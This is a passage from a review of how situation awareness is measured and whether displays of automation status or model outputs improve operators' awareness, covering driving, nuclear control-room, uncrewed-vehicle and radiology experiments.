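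In an online experiment, some participants had the chart and others had an ordinary chatbot interface. People misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse, so there were many errors for a chart to correct. Participants with the chart trusted the system significantly more and were enthusiastic about it, but they did not revise their chatbots any differently. The researchers also used the model's activations to decide what counted as a misjudgement, and a chatbot's activations at the end of its instructions may not match how it behaves twenty messages later.

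The prediction test that Karvonen, Ong and colleagues gave to AI agents would suit these users too. Researchers could show people a conversation and a proposed change to the instructions, ask how the change would alter the chatbot's reply, and compare the predictions of people who have the dashboard with those of people who don't.

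## Measuring whether a display improves situation awareness

People liked the chatbot dashboards, but that doesn't show they understood the chatbots better. To find out whether a display improves understanding, researchers have to ask questions with right and wrong answers or watch what people do. Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, notes that new systems often have to maintain or improve operators' situation awareness, but testers have no standard way to measure it.

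*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 earlier reviews, which covered at least 477 studies, and identified 38 tools for measuring situation awareness. Some use questions with checkable answers, and others rely on operators' self-ratings, observers' ratings or physiological signals. Evidence that the tools work was limited for most of them. The paper recommends the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) as current best practice.

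### Questions with right answers

SAGAT is a *freeze probe*. The experimenter stops a simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays, asks the operator about the situation and checks the answers against the facts. The questions cover all three of Endsley's levels. Suppose a simulated drive freezes on a cold morning just before the icy junction, with a van waiting in the side road:

- Perception: "Is there a vehicle in the side road ahead?"
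- Comprehension: "Is your speed too high for the road surface at the junction?"
- Projection: "If the van pulls out two seconds from now, will you be able to stop in time?"

If the dashboard has an ice warning, "Is there ice ahead?" is a poor question, because a correct answer may show only that the driver read the warning. The questions about speed and stopping are a better test of what the driver made of it. Some questions should concern things the display leaves out, such as the van. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, point out that a test of one pre-defined hazard can miss lapses elsewhere. (This is Tristan Endsley, not Mica.)

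Moens and colleagues recommend that freezes come at random, three to six minutes apart, with none in the first three minutes and at least two or three in each scenario. Each should last no more than two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions. They also recommend that researchers score the three levels separately and publish their questions.

SAGAT is mostly suited to simulators because real traffic can't be frozen while drivers answer questions. Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued in 1995 that the questions may also change what they measure. A driver who has answered one question about grip may look out for ice for the rest of the session. If the questions also alert drivers without the display to ice, the display will seem to add less than it would in ordinary driving.

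In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the task keeps running and the displays stay visible while the operator answers questions one at a time. The operator can put off each question until a convenient moment, and the experimenter records the accuracy and speed of the answers. The method suits displays that people consult rather than memorise, since an operator who can find a fact in a second may not need to remember it. But operators can look up an answer they did not know, and if they put questions off until they are less busy, the test will miss the moments when awareness is worst.

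Mica Endsley, who developed SAGAT, compared it with SPAM in a meta-analysis published online in 2019 and in print in 2021. Moens and colleagues report that SAGAT detected the expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended, while SPAM did so in 64%. They also report that SPAM harmed performance or added to workload in six of 15 studies, while SAGAT did so in none of 11.

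These figures favour SAGAT, but they come from its inventor. They also depend on the assumption that the expected differences are real. If a new display has no effect on awareness, a method that finds no difference is correct, but this scoring counts it as a failure.

### Self-ratings

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, asks operators for ten ratings from 1 to 7 after the task. Three concern the demands on their attention (*D*), such as how complex the situation was. Four concern the attention they had to give (*S*), such as how well they concentrated. Three concern their understanding (*U*), including the quality of their information. Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, give the formula:

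SART = *U* − (*D* − *S*)

If the ratings add up to 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 16 for supply, the score is 15 − (12 − 16) = 19. Scores can range from −14 to 46.

The formula lowers the score when a task gets harder, even if the operator understands it just as well. In *Investigating the role of flight phase and task difficulty on low-time pilot performance*, the average score of inexperienced pilots fell from 21.2 on easy simulated flights to 17.8 on difficult ones. Their understanding ratings did not differ significantly between the easy and difficult flights. Changes in demand and supply account for about nine-tenths of the fall.

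People also can't rate their awareness of something they have overlooked. In most of the studies that Moens and colleagues cover, SART scores did not correlate significantly with answers to factual questions, and self-ratings seem largely to reflect confidence. However, Wattearachchi and colleagues found a correlation between SART and SAGAT scores among 31 people guiding a simulated swarm of robots.

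SART takes little effort to administer, and researchers can use it after real work. They can also compare its ratings with answers to factual questions to detect a display that raises operators' confidence without raising their accuracy, which may be dangerous. SART ratings alone are poor evidence that a display has improved awareness.

### Behaviour and physiological signals

Researchers can also record whether operators detect a hazard, how long they take, and what they do next. In automated driving, a common measure is takeover time, the number of seconds a driver takes to assume control after the car requests it. These measures are closer than any questionnaire to what matters on the road, but they don't clearly show how aware the driver is. One driver may grab the wheel within a second because of a beep, with no idea what is wrong, while another may take three seconds because she is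 checking for the hazard. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* raises the general concern that performance and awareness may be different things.

Some researchers are trying to infer awareness without interrupting the operator. Smith and colleagues had 31 people run a flight simulator while wearing six kinds of sensors, which recorded signals such as eye movements, heart activity and the brain's electrical activity (EEG). They paused the task 12 times to ask questions, then used statistical models to try to predict the scores from the signals.

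On held-out trials, a single model using all the sensors explained 36% of the variance in overall scores. Combining separate predictions from each sensor raised this to 41%, and combining only eye tracking and EEG gave 48%. At 48%, the typical error is only about 28% smaller than it would be from always guessing the average. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions may not yet be good enough to guide a system in real time. Each person's trials also appeared in both the fitting and the test data, so some of the accuracy may come from differences in how well people generally scored, and the predictions might be worse for a new operator.

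*Multimodal approach to situation awareness classification using physiological sensors* (Shen, 2026) used physiological data from 31 people on the same simulator task to classify awareness as high or low. The predictions beat simple baselines for perception and comprehension, but not for projection. Smith and colleagues, however, had found projection the easiest of the three levels to predict.

Eye tracking mainly shows what someone looked at, and its value seems to depend on how realistic the test is. *Mapping Cognitive Fidelity in Joint Cognitive Systems*, a meta-analysis of 26 studies, found an average correlation of about 0.48 between gaze and performance in simulations that closely preserved the mental demands of the real task, and about 0.18 in less faithful ones.

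*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that estimates what a person knows about their surroundings without using wearable sensors. The robot follows the person around a simulated house, works out which objects have come into their view, and keeps a map of where they presumably think everything is. When nothing in the house had moved, the map was off by less than 0.25 metres per object on average. But the method assumes that people notice whatever is in front of them, so it would count a driver as aware of a hazard that she had looked at but not noticed.

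### Awareness and performance

Better awareness does not guarantee better performance. Wattearachchi and colleagues cite a study in which a new fighter aircraft improved pilots' awareness but not their mission results, partly because the pilots had not yet adapted their tactics.

In Mica Endsley's meta-analysis, the average correlation between awareness and performance was 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected that she had averaged only results that were statistically significant or nearly so. When they used all 241 results in 38 of the same papers, the average for all measures fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

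She had also counted a paper as fully supporting the link if even one of its results was significant. By Bakdash and colleagues' figures, a typical study with 24 participants and a true correlation of 0.29 has a 41% chance of a significant result on any one test. If the study runs three independent tests, it has about an 80% chance of at least one significant result.

In a broader meta-analysis, Bakdash and colleagues (2021) pooled 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between situation awareness and performance. At that level, someone with above-average awareness has roughly a 58% chance of above-average performance. The plausible range for individual results ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so the link may be strong in some tasks and absent in others.

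*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (Yuan, Zhao and Jia, 2026) synthesises 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and describes the link between situation awareness and performance as moderately positive. A moderate correlation is conventionally around 0.3, close to both of Bakdash's averages.

None of these correlations shows how performance changes when a display raises an operator's awareness. They may arise because more skilled operators have better awareness and also perform better. An experiment on a display should therefore measure both awareness and performance.

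### Why hits alone mislead

The most obvious measure of performance is the share of hazards that operators catch, but operators can raise it just by reporting more. Suppose a test has 100 moments with a hazard and 900 without:

| | Hazards caught | False alarms | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the display | 60 of 100 (60%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 1.53 |
| With the display | 80 of 100 (80%) | 225 of 900 (25%) | 1.52 |

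The last column comes from signal detection theory. It treats each moment as giving the operator some amount of evidence for a hazard, and assumes that the operator reports one when the evidence passes a threshold. The measure *d*′ ("d prime") estimates how well the operator can tell hazards from harmless moments, wherever that threshold lies:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 60% into 0.25 and 10% into −1.28. Without the display, *d*′ is therefore 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53.

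With the display, *d*′ is practically the same. Operators report more hazards but are no better at telling hazards from harmless moments. If they had accepted 25% false alarms without the display, they would have caught about 80% of the hazards anyway, so telling them to be more cautious might have worked as well. The change may still be worthwhile if missing a hazard is bad enough to justify 135 extra false alarms for 20 extra catches. If the display had raised hits to 80% and left false alarms at 10%, *d*′ would have risen to 2.12, meaning operators had become better at telling the two apart.

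The same logic applies to true-or-false questions about the situation, since someone who answers "true" every time will get every true statement right. Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)*, use signal detection theory to measure awareness separately from any tendency to favor one answer.

The formula for *d*′ assumes that the evidence varies equally for hazards and harmless moments. When this is false, *d*′ can differ between two groups that discriminate equally well. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* reports simulations in which these false differences became more common as the amount of data grew. A safer approach is to ask operators how confident they are in each report, then compare hits and false alarms at several thresholds instead of one.

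### A fair test of a display

Suppose researchers want to know whether drivers benefit from seeing what a model has detected about the road, as well as its advice to slow down. They need four groups of drivers, assigned at random:

| Condition | What drivers see | What the test cannot show without it |
|---|---|---|
| No display | The road only | Whether any version of the display helps |
| Recommendation alone | "Slow down" | Whether the internals add anything to the advice |
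| Recommendation plus internals | "Slow down", with the suspected ice marked on the road | Whether the proposed display works |
| Recommendation plus an uninformative graphic | "Slow down", with a marker of the same size and brightness that has nothing to do with ice | Whether drivers benefit from the information or just from having something extra to look at |

Suppose *d*′ is 1.5 with no display, 2.0 with the recommendation alone, and 2.3 with the internals added. The increase from 2.0 to 2.3 suggests that the internals help, unless *d*′ is also 2.3 with the uninformative graphic. In that case, the marker probably just made drivers more alert. The graphic must also be harmless, because marking ice where there is none would mislead drivers and make the real display look better by comparison.

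The test should include some hazards that unaided drivers are known to overlook, which researchers can identify beforehand with a separate group of drivers. If drivers already catch 95% of the hazards in the test, even a good display can help very little, and the researchers would learn nothing about whether it reveals overlooked information.

The test should also include hazards that the model misses. Otherwise, drivers who simply obey the display will do well, and researchers won't know whether they still watch the road themselves. The test needs harmless moments that the model wrongly flags too, to show whether drivers can reject bad advice.

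Realistic error rates make the model's misses difficult to study. If the model misses one hazard in 100, a session with 20 hazards will contain no miss about 82% of the time. But if experimenters made the model fail half the time, drivers would soon learn to ignore the display. Experimenters can instead place a miss or two late in the session, after drivers have had time to form an opinion of the display, and report the results for those events separately.

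Using the same drivers in every condition would save money, but a driver who has learned from the display that the junction freezes will still know it when the display is off. Separate groups avoid this problem but require many more people. Researchers need about 64 people in each group, or 256 for all four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between two groups. The median study in Bakdash and colleagues' 2020 analysis had 24 participants.

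## What experiments with drivers, control-room crews and robot supervisors found

Researchers have tested many displays of what an automated system is doing, but few that show operators the inside of a trained network. Some displays show engineered status, meaning facts that designers built into the system, such as which valve a controller will close next. Others show a trained detector's output, such as the outline of each pedestrian it has found. Experiments on both kinds help show whether extra information about automation improves an operator's understanding of the situation. They are weaker evidence about displays of learned representations, which are likely to contain more errors and be harder to read.

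### Hazards marked on the windscreen

*Catch My Drift* (Lindemann, Lee and Rigoll, 2018) reports one of the clearest gains. In the study, 32 licensed drivers rode in a simulated self-driving car for four trips of about three minutes each through a virtual city. Two trips were in clear weather and two in fog that hid everything more than about 50 metres away. Every trip included sudden hazards, such as a child crossing from behind cover or a parked car pulling out late.

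On half of the trips, the windscreen showed why the car was behaving as it did. It outlined direct threats in red, drew arrows on the road for traffic approaching a junction, and marked where the car would stop. On the other trips it showed only basic information such as speed and directions. The researchers had scripted every hazard and engineered the display, so unlike a real detector, it would not be expected to miss a hazard or show one that wasn't there.

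The simulation froze several times on each trip, and the drivers answered questions about what they had seen, why the car had braked, or what it would do next. Their average scores, as a share of the available points, were:

| Weather | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50% | 70% |
| Fog | 39% | 65% |

Each trip had 10 to 12 points available, so the display added about two correct answers in clear weather and three in fog. The effect sizes were 0.74 and 1.13, conventionally considered medium and large. Fog lowered scores by 11 percentage points without the display and by 5 with it, but the difference between those drops was not statistically significant.

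Some questions were about facts the display had just shown, such as the directions from which other cars were entering a junction. When drivers had to point out threats, they earned points for real ones and lost none for false ones, so they would tend to score higher if the red outlines encouraged them to mark more objects. About half the questions tested perception, and too few tested comprehension and projection to score those levels separately.

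The drivers also rated their own awareness from 1 to 19. In fog, the average rating rose from 8.3 without the display to 13.4 with it. Without the display, drivers who rated themselves higher tended to score better (a correlation of 0.38), but with it the correlation was no longer significant. Lindemann and colleagues suggest that the display may have led people to overestimate their awareness. They argue that even a purely subjective gain is useful in a car that never needs its driver's help. Their argument is reasonable for such a car, but not for one that may hand back control at the icy junction.

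### Colouring in what a detector found

A real car's display would have to rely on an imperfect detector. In *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) used semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel of a picture to a class such as pedestrian, vehicle or road sign. Software then colours in the objects, so a passenger can see what the car has detected and what it has missed.

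In the first of two online experiments, 32 people watched 50-second videos of a simulated ride, in which the colouring was always perfect. Their average awareness score on SART, the self-rating questionnaire, was 16.3 with no colouring and 19.6 when the windscreen coloured both moving objects and road signs. When the same colouring appeared on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard, the average was 16.9, and people found the tablet more demanding than the windscreen. Colley and colleagues think this is because viewers have to match the picture on the tablet with the road.

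The second experiment used a real ride through the German city of Ulm and a real segmentation network. The colours flickered where the network was unsure, and the researchers kept the flicker to convey this. Forty-one people watched the ride with and without colouring. The average SART score was 16.6 without colouring and 21.0 with it, a gain of 4.4 points, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8 to 7.0. Part of the gain came from people's ratings of their understanding, and part from their ratings of how much attention they had given, which reflect effort rather than awareness.

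Participants in the first experiment also estimated how far away the car could detect objects. The correct answer was 35 metres. They guessed about 30 metres for moving objects and 35 for fixed ones, and the displays made no significant difference.

One participant in the second experiment wrote that the colouring had revealed how poor the car's recognition was, and that they had trusted it more without the display. Average trust was nearly identical in the two conditions, at 3.31 and 3.32, but opposite reactions may have cancelled out, with some people trusting the car less after seeing its mistakes and others trusting it more after seeing its successes.

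Everyone in these experiments saw a ride both with and without the colouring, so they could compare the two and probably guess which one the researchers hoped would do better.

### Predictions and planned paths

In the group's next experiment, each person saw only one version of the video, so nobody could make that comparison. Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, randomly assigned 216 people to eight versions of a real ride. The versions combined three overlays:

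- **Detection:** the network's coloured pedestrians, vehicles and signs.
- **Prediction:** a circle above each pedestrian to show whether another network expected that person to cross, and arrows for the paths of other cars.
- **Planning:** arrows for the car's own path.

The researchers drew all the arrows by hand, because they had no suitable software that could predict cars' paths from video alone.

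SART scores did not differ significantly between the eight versions (*p* = 0.51). About half the participants saw the detection overlay, so a benefit as large as the one in 2021 would very probably have shown up. The paper contradicts itself about the ratings of understanding, which are one part of the score, reporting first no significant effects and then a significant effect of the detection overlay.

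Displaying predictions mostly made the ride in this experiment harder to follow, although it should help with projection, the last of Endsley's levels. Average mental workload was 12.4 out of 20 with the predictions and 9.9 without them, and people found the picture more cluttered. Those who saw the predictions also thought the car was worse at recognising pedestrians (4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.7). Colley and colleagues take this as a sign that people trust such cars too much when they cannot see how the cars work. That may be right, but the experiment did not measure how well the car performed, so it is unclear which group's opinion was more accurate.

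In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) looked for a better way to draw uncertain paths. In a simulation, each of 280 people saw either one of twelve designs or no paths. The designs varied in shape (a line, a double line or a widening cone), in whether the colour ran from blue for certain to red for uncertain, and in whether the path faded out. Overall SART scores did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.07), but with about 21 people in each group, the experiment could detect only a large difference between two designs. People rated their understanding somewhat higher with the plain line than with the other shapes, and lower when the path faded out.

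The researchers therefore used a coloured line in a second experiment with 238 people. This time a trained network predicted other cars' paths for the next three seconds, and planning software calculated the car's own path. People watched nearly seven minutes of real driving with the predictions, the car's own path, both or neither. SART scores again did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.57), although showing the car's own path raised the ratings of understanding slightly, from 13.8 to 14.6.

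Showing the car's own path raised trust from 3.41 to 3.71 out of 5, whereas in the 2022 experiment it had lowered trust from 3.54 to 3.11. The later ride went through a calmer town, and its path came from planning software instead of a video editor, but neither experiment can show whether these differences caused the opposite results. Trust moved in opposite directions while overall awareness ratings did not detectably change, so a rise in trust is poor evidence that a display has improved awareness.

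People's comments may also be unreliable. Several participants in the experiment were astonished at how well the network predicted other cars' paths. It had won a forecasting contest in 2019, but its miss rate on the contest's data was 63%.

### Repeated rides and real takeovers

People may need more than one ride to learn to use a display. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025), 50 people watched an eight-minute ride every morning and evening for three days. The display used real neural networks to colour in road users and signs and to predict which pedestrians would cross. Trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.92 on the third, and people felt safer. Situation awareness scores (SART) hardly changed from day to day (*p* = 0.90).

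Everyone saw the overlays on every ride, so the experiment cannot show whether trust rose because of the overlays or because of familiarity. Six rides without an accident might have raised trust even without the overlays. Jansen and colleagues mention an earlier simulator study in which trust stayed stable over five days of automated driving, but that study tested a different system and did not include overlays of this kind.

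The Ulm participants watched videos and imagined sitting in the car. They could not steer or brake, so the experiments could not test whether they would have reacted better in an emergency. Their answers describe what it is like to be a passenger with this information.

Colley and colleagues cite two 2013 studies of people who had to drive. In one, Beller and colleagues showed drivers a simple human-like symbol when the automation reached its limits. Drivers had more time left before a collision when they took over, and their awareness and trust were higher. In the other, Helldin and colleagues used bars to show how well the car could drive itself. Drivers again took over sooner, but they trusted the automation less. Both displays reduced the system's state to a single signal, and neither showed what the problem was. That may be enough for a quick takeover, but a driver deciding whether to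 brake gently on ice would also need to know the cause.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

The participants in control-room research are more experienced. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in a simulator of a whole nuclear power plant. All three tested engineered status, and crew performance was the main question.

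The first two experiments dealt with automation of individual components. For example, an interlock blocks an action until some condition is met, and a controller keeps a quantity such as a water level near its target. Crews cannot always see what these devices are doing. The new displays showed this activity, which appeared to improve the crews' performance in both experiments.

In the third experiment, the automation carried out operating procedures to control steps in running the plant, and separate displays presented it as an agent. The benefits found earlier did not appear.

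Skraaning and Jamieson attribute the benefits at component level to revealing influences of automation that are otherwise hidden. For example, if a valve will not open and the display shows that an interlock is holding it shut, the operator can deal with the missing condition instead of looking for a fault in the valve. But when an agent carries out procedures, the crew has to follow a long series of actions and reasons while still watching the plant. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, warn that showing the workings of automation can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. They cite a 2009 simulator experiment, presumably the third one described in the earlier paper.

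The explanation is plausible, but the third experiment seems to have changed two things at once, using a different kind of automation and putting the information on separate displays. A better test would show the agent's status on the plant displays that crews already watch. If crews then performed better, the separate displays would be the more likely cause of the trouble.

Skraaning and colleagues illustrate the danger of hidden automation with the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's new engines made pilots more likely to point the nose up too steeply, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated a steep climb. Boeing expected the software to work reliably in the background and left it out of the flight crew manual. In two fatal crashes, the sensor was faulty, and the pilots fought a system they could not see or understand.

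Electronic stability control in cars also works silently, and it saves thousands of lives a year. Skraaning and colleagues therefore do not recommend displaying everything. They speculate that MCAS might have been safe to leave in the background if, among other changes, it had compared several sensors. But working silently can also hide information about the environment. If a car corrects a small skid without telling the driver, the driver may not learn that the road is icy.

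The same report discusses systems that learn, which even their developers may not fully understand. It suggests giving operators a simplified reason for each decision, as a compromise between showing everything and showing nothing. It reports no test of this with nuclear crews.

### Robots, uncrewed vehicles and ships

The three-tier transparency model that Chen and colleagues developed for the US Army has been the basis of many experiments on agents and robots. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the attempts to validate it and found little evidence about situation awareness. Three of the experimental papers reported no results on situation awareness. In 2016 Selkowitz and colleagues found several of the predicted improvements, but the effects were small. In 2020 Guznov and colleagues varied how much a robot communicated while people supervised it following a path, and found no effect on the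 supervisors' awareness.

The evidence on performance and trust was somewhat stronger but inconsistent. The experiments are hard to compare, partly because designers have sorted the same kind of information into different tiers, so "tier two" in one experiment may resemble "tier three" in another. Skraaning and colleagues also say that the model's predictions need testing against a control condition.

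Other researchers have judged displays by the decisions people make. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants chose uncrewed vehicles for missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice, with either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. More transparency made them more accurate at both time limits, but it did not make up for the harm done by the shorter one. This limitation is important for live warnings on the road, where even 12 seconds is a long time.

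*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) found that transparency did not improve accuracy. Without transparency, people took longer over high-risk decisions; with it, they did not, and they also checked the automation less often. The paper describes this as a benefit, which it would be if the checks were unnecessary, but operators who check less will also catch fewer of the automation's mistakes.

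In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people who could choose how much information they saw were no more accurate than people given a fixed amount. Another reason not to rely on letting operators choose when hazards are involved is that an operator who has overlooked something may not know when to ask for more detail.

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) separates information from advice, as a fair test of an ice display would also have to. Extra information improved performance only when a recommendation came with it. This is discouraging for displays that mark a hazard and leave the decision to the operator. But the result may not apply to every hazard. A driver who sees ice marked on the road hardly needs to be told to slow down, whereas choosing between several vehicles with different strengths takes more thought.

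Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested two forms of transparency in a simplified task of avoiding collisions at sea. In one experiment, instructions given beforehand explained which features of the situation the automated aid used. People then followed its recommendations more often and did better. In the other, the aid showed how confident it was in each recommendation, which brought no benefit.

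The difference fits the idea that people can learn a lasting pattern before the work starts, while live information competes for their attention. But the two experiments also gave people different information. An explanation of what an aid takes into account, unlike a confidence figure, helps a person judge when the aid may have left something out. To separate timing from content, researchers would have to give the same explanation to one group before the task and to another during it.

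### Why the reviews disagree

In a 2022 review of 17 experiments, Koen van de Merwe and colleagues found that transparency had a promising effect on situation awareness and performance, without adding mental workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised agents. The results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had built the new information into the main display.

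Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, was much more sceptical and concluded that there was little evidence for transparency as a general design principle. The presentation compares the work with three earlier reviews, including *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) and a 2020 review by Bhaskara and colleagues.

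| Review | Studies | Method | Basis for comparing studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskara and colleagues, 2020 | 5 | Narrative | The three-tier model |
| Van de Merwe and colleagues, 2022 | 17 | Narrative | Type of task |
| Sargent and colleagues, 2023 | 81 | Partly statistical | Not specified |
| Rajabiyazdi, 2023 | 46 | Statistical | Kinds of information added |

In a narrative review, the reviewer describes the results and looks for a trend. The reviewer can consider details that are hard to quantify, such as the operators' tasks, but has no fixed rule for weighing a large experiment against a small one, or a strong effect against one that barely reached significance.

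A meta-analysis converts each result into a common unit, here the effect size *d*. It then calculates a weighted average:

average = Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = 1 / (*v*ᵢ + τ²)

Here *v*ᵢ is the uncertainty in experiment *i*, so more precise experiments get more weight. τ² measures how much the true effect varies between experiments. If τ² is large, the weights become more equal, because even a very precise experiment estimates the effect only for its own task and display.

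Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten experiments have an average effect of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.15. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.49. It includes zero, so the experiments have not established an average gain, though a moderate one is still possible. If τ is 0.4, a team that builds a new display faces far more uncertainty than this. The true effect in its own setting could plausibly be anywhere from

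0.20 ± 2.3 × √(0.4² + 0.15²)

or about −0.8 to 1.2. That range covers serious harm as well as a very large benefit. A narrative review of the same ten experiments might report, accurately, that most had found an improvement.

In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. Many were not comparable. Some displays added one kind of information, such as the automation's reasons, while others added several, so Rajabiyazdi analysed the two groups separately. One analysis pooled ten studies. Rajabiyazdi wrote that "we cannot conclude that, on average, transparency intervention improves task performance" in comparable studies. This does not show that transparency fails to improve performance.

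The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The 2022 review's most positive conclusions concerned particular kinds of work, while the meta-analysis estimated an average across tasks. The review also covered awareness, but the disappointing result concerns performance alone, because only 12 of Rajabiyazdi's 46 experiments measured awareness and the 2023 presentation had not yet pooled them. A display could improve awareness without changing performance, especially if the task leaves people little room to act on what they know.

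Both conclusions depend on which experiments researchers chose to publish. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for publication bias or assessed the quality of the studies. If experiments that found no benefit were less likely to be published, the true average would be lower than the published one.

### How many displays showed learned internals

The experiments come from twelve works: five on driving, one on nuclear control rooms, five on uncrewed vehicles, ships and similar decision tasks, and one by Rajabiyazdi on industrial maintenance. In seven of them, the displays showed engineered status or other designer-supplied information about an aid. In four, all driving studies from the Ulm group, the displays showed the outputs of trained networks, sometimes alongside simulated or hand-drawn information.

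Only Rajabiyazdi's maintenance experiment showed people part of what a trained model had learned. Twenty-four chemical engineering students judged whether parts of a hydraulic system, such as a pump or a valve, needed replacing. A model trained on sensor data assessed the same parts. The display showed how much each measurement had contributed to the model's assessment, the decision rules behind it, or both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that these explanations improved the students' performance, their trust, their workload or their decisions about when to rely on the model.

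That experiment did not measure situation awareness, and its model was a set of decision trees that the researchers kept small so that people could follow them. The trees' rules are much easier to display than an embedding with hundreds of numbers. So none of the twelve works tested whether showing operators a neural network's learned representation improves their situation awareness.

Hazards that unaided operators had missed are almost as rare in these experiments. Four of the five driving studies included no scored questions about particular hazards, and the uncrewed-vehicle and ship tasks mainly tested whether people used an aid's advice well. The nuclear crews did see automation that had been hidden from them, which counts as overlooked information, but the plant's designers already knew about it.

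Lindemann and colleagues came closest to testing whether a display can show drivers what they would overlook. They adjusted their hazards in informal trials so that people would find them neither obvious nor impossible to notice, and without the display drivers earned only half the available points even in clear weather. But they did not first record which hazards a separate group of drivers missed and then use those. They had also written every hazard into the simulation themselves, so no model had to discover them.

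## How a display can make operators miss other things or trust too much

A display that points out one hazard can make an operator miss another. For example, a driver looking at an ice marker isn't watching the van in the side road. The display can also raise so many false alerts that she stops responding to them, or lead her to follow a model that is wrong.

### Attention drawn to the marker

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested how marking some targets affects the detection of others. Sixteen people, half of them military, sat in a room with hilly terrain on its walls and searched for tanks, soldiers and land mines. They wore glasses that simulated a helmet display. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, but not towards soldiers, and became a lock-on symbol when the target came into view.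 On one trial in ten, there was also a nuclear device close to a tank or a soldier. No arrow pointed to the device, but it stood out from the background more than the other targets, and participants were told to report it before anything else.

The arrows greatly shortened the search for mines, although people found nearly all the mines with or without arrows. But people reported the nuclear device on only 53% of trials when it was near a tank marked with an arrow, compared with 72% when it was near a soldier with no arrow.

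The experiment's design may explain part of that gap, because each trial ended once a person had reported one object. The arrow led people to the tank quickly, which left them less time to come across the device. But something similar probably happens at work, when a person finds what the display pointed to and moves on.

Pilots have the same problem with head-up displays, which project flight data onto their view ahead. A National Academies report notes that these displays help pilots stay on course but also make them more likely to miss rare events, such as an aircraft moving onto the runway as they come in to land. Clutter may be part of the reason, since the symbols cover some of the pilot's view.

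People also miss unexpected things without any display. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. About 83% failed to notice a picture of a gorilla in the last scan, although it was 48 times the size of an average nodule. The search task already narrows attention, and a marker narrows it further.

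More recent evidence that markers make people miss unmarked targets is weaker. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) reports three search experiments, using a wide monitor, an augmented-reality headset and virtual reality. In all three, people made more errors on an unmarked priority target when the display marked the routine target. But when Warden pooled the results of 119 people, the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.14), with a plausible range from about 1 percentage point fewer errors to 10 more. Priority targets were rare, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest effect, but a loss of 19 points, as in 1998, seems unlikely in these tasks.

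In mammography, software has drawn boxes around suspicious areas since the late 1990s. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (Kunar, Montana and Watson, 2024) cites clinical studies in which readers missed more cancers when the software had not marked them. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson) describes two ways this can happen. A box draws the search towards one area, so people search the rest less. It can also sway their judgement of a mass they have already found. In one experiment, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when the box was somewhere else.

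Prompts can also counteract a lapse of attention. Radiologists sometimes stop searching once they have found one obvious tumour. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, a study of liver CT scans, AI prompts helped radiologists find more tumours that had spread from the bowel when the radiologists were reporting only suspected tumours of that kind. Their specificity, the share of harmless findings they correctly left alone, did not fall. They also read the scans faster. The AI by itself detected 85.3% of tumours at least 10 mm across but did poorly on those under 5 mm. Radiologists using the prompts could therefore find more tumours overall but miss more of the smallest ones, which the prompts mostly left unmarked.

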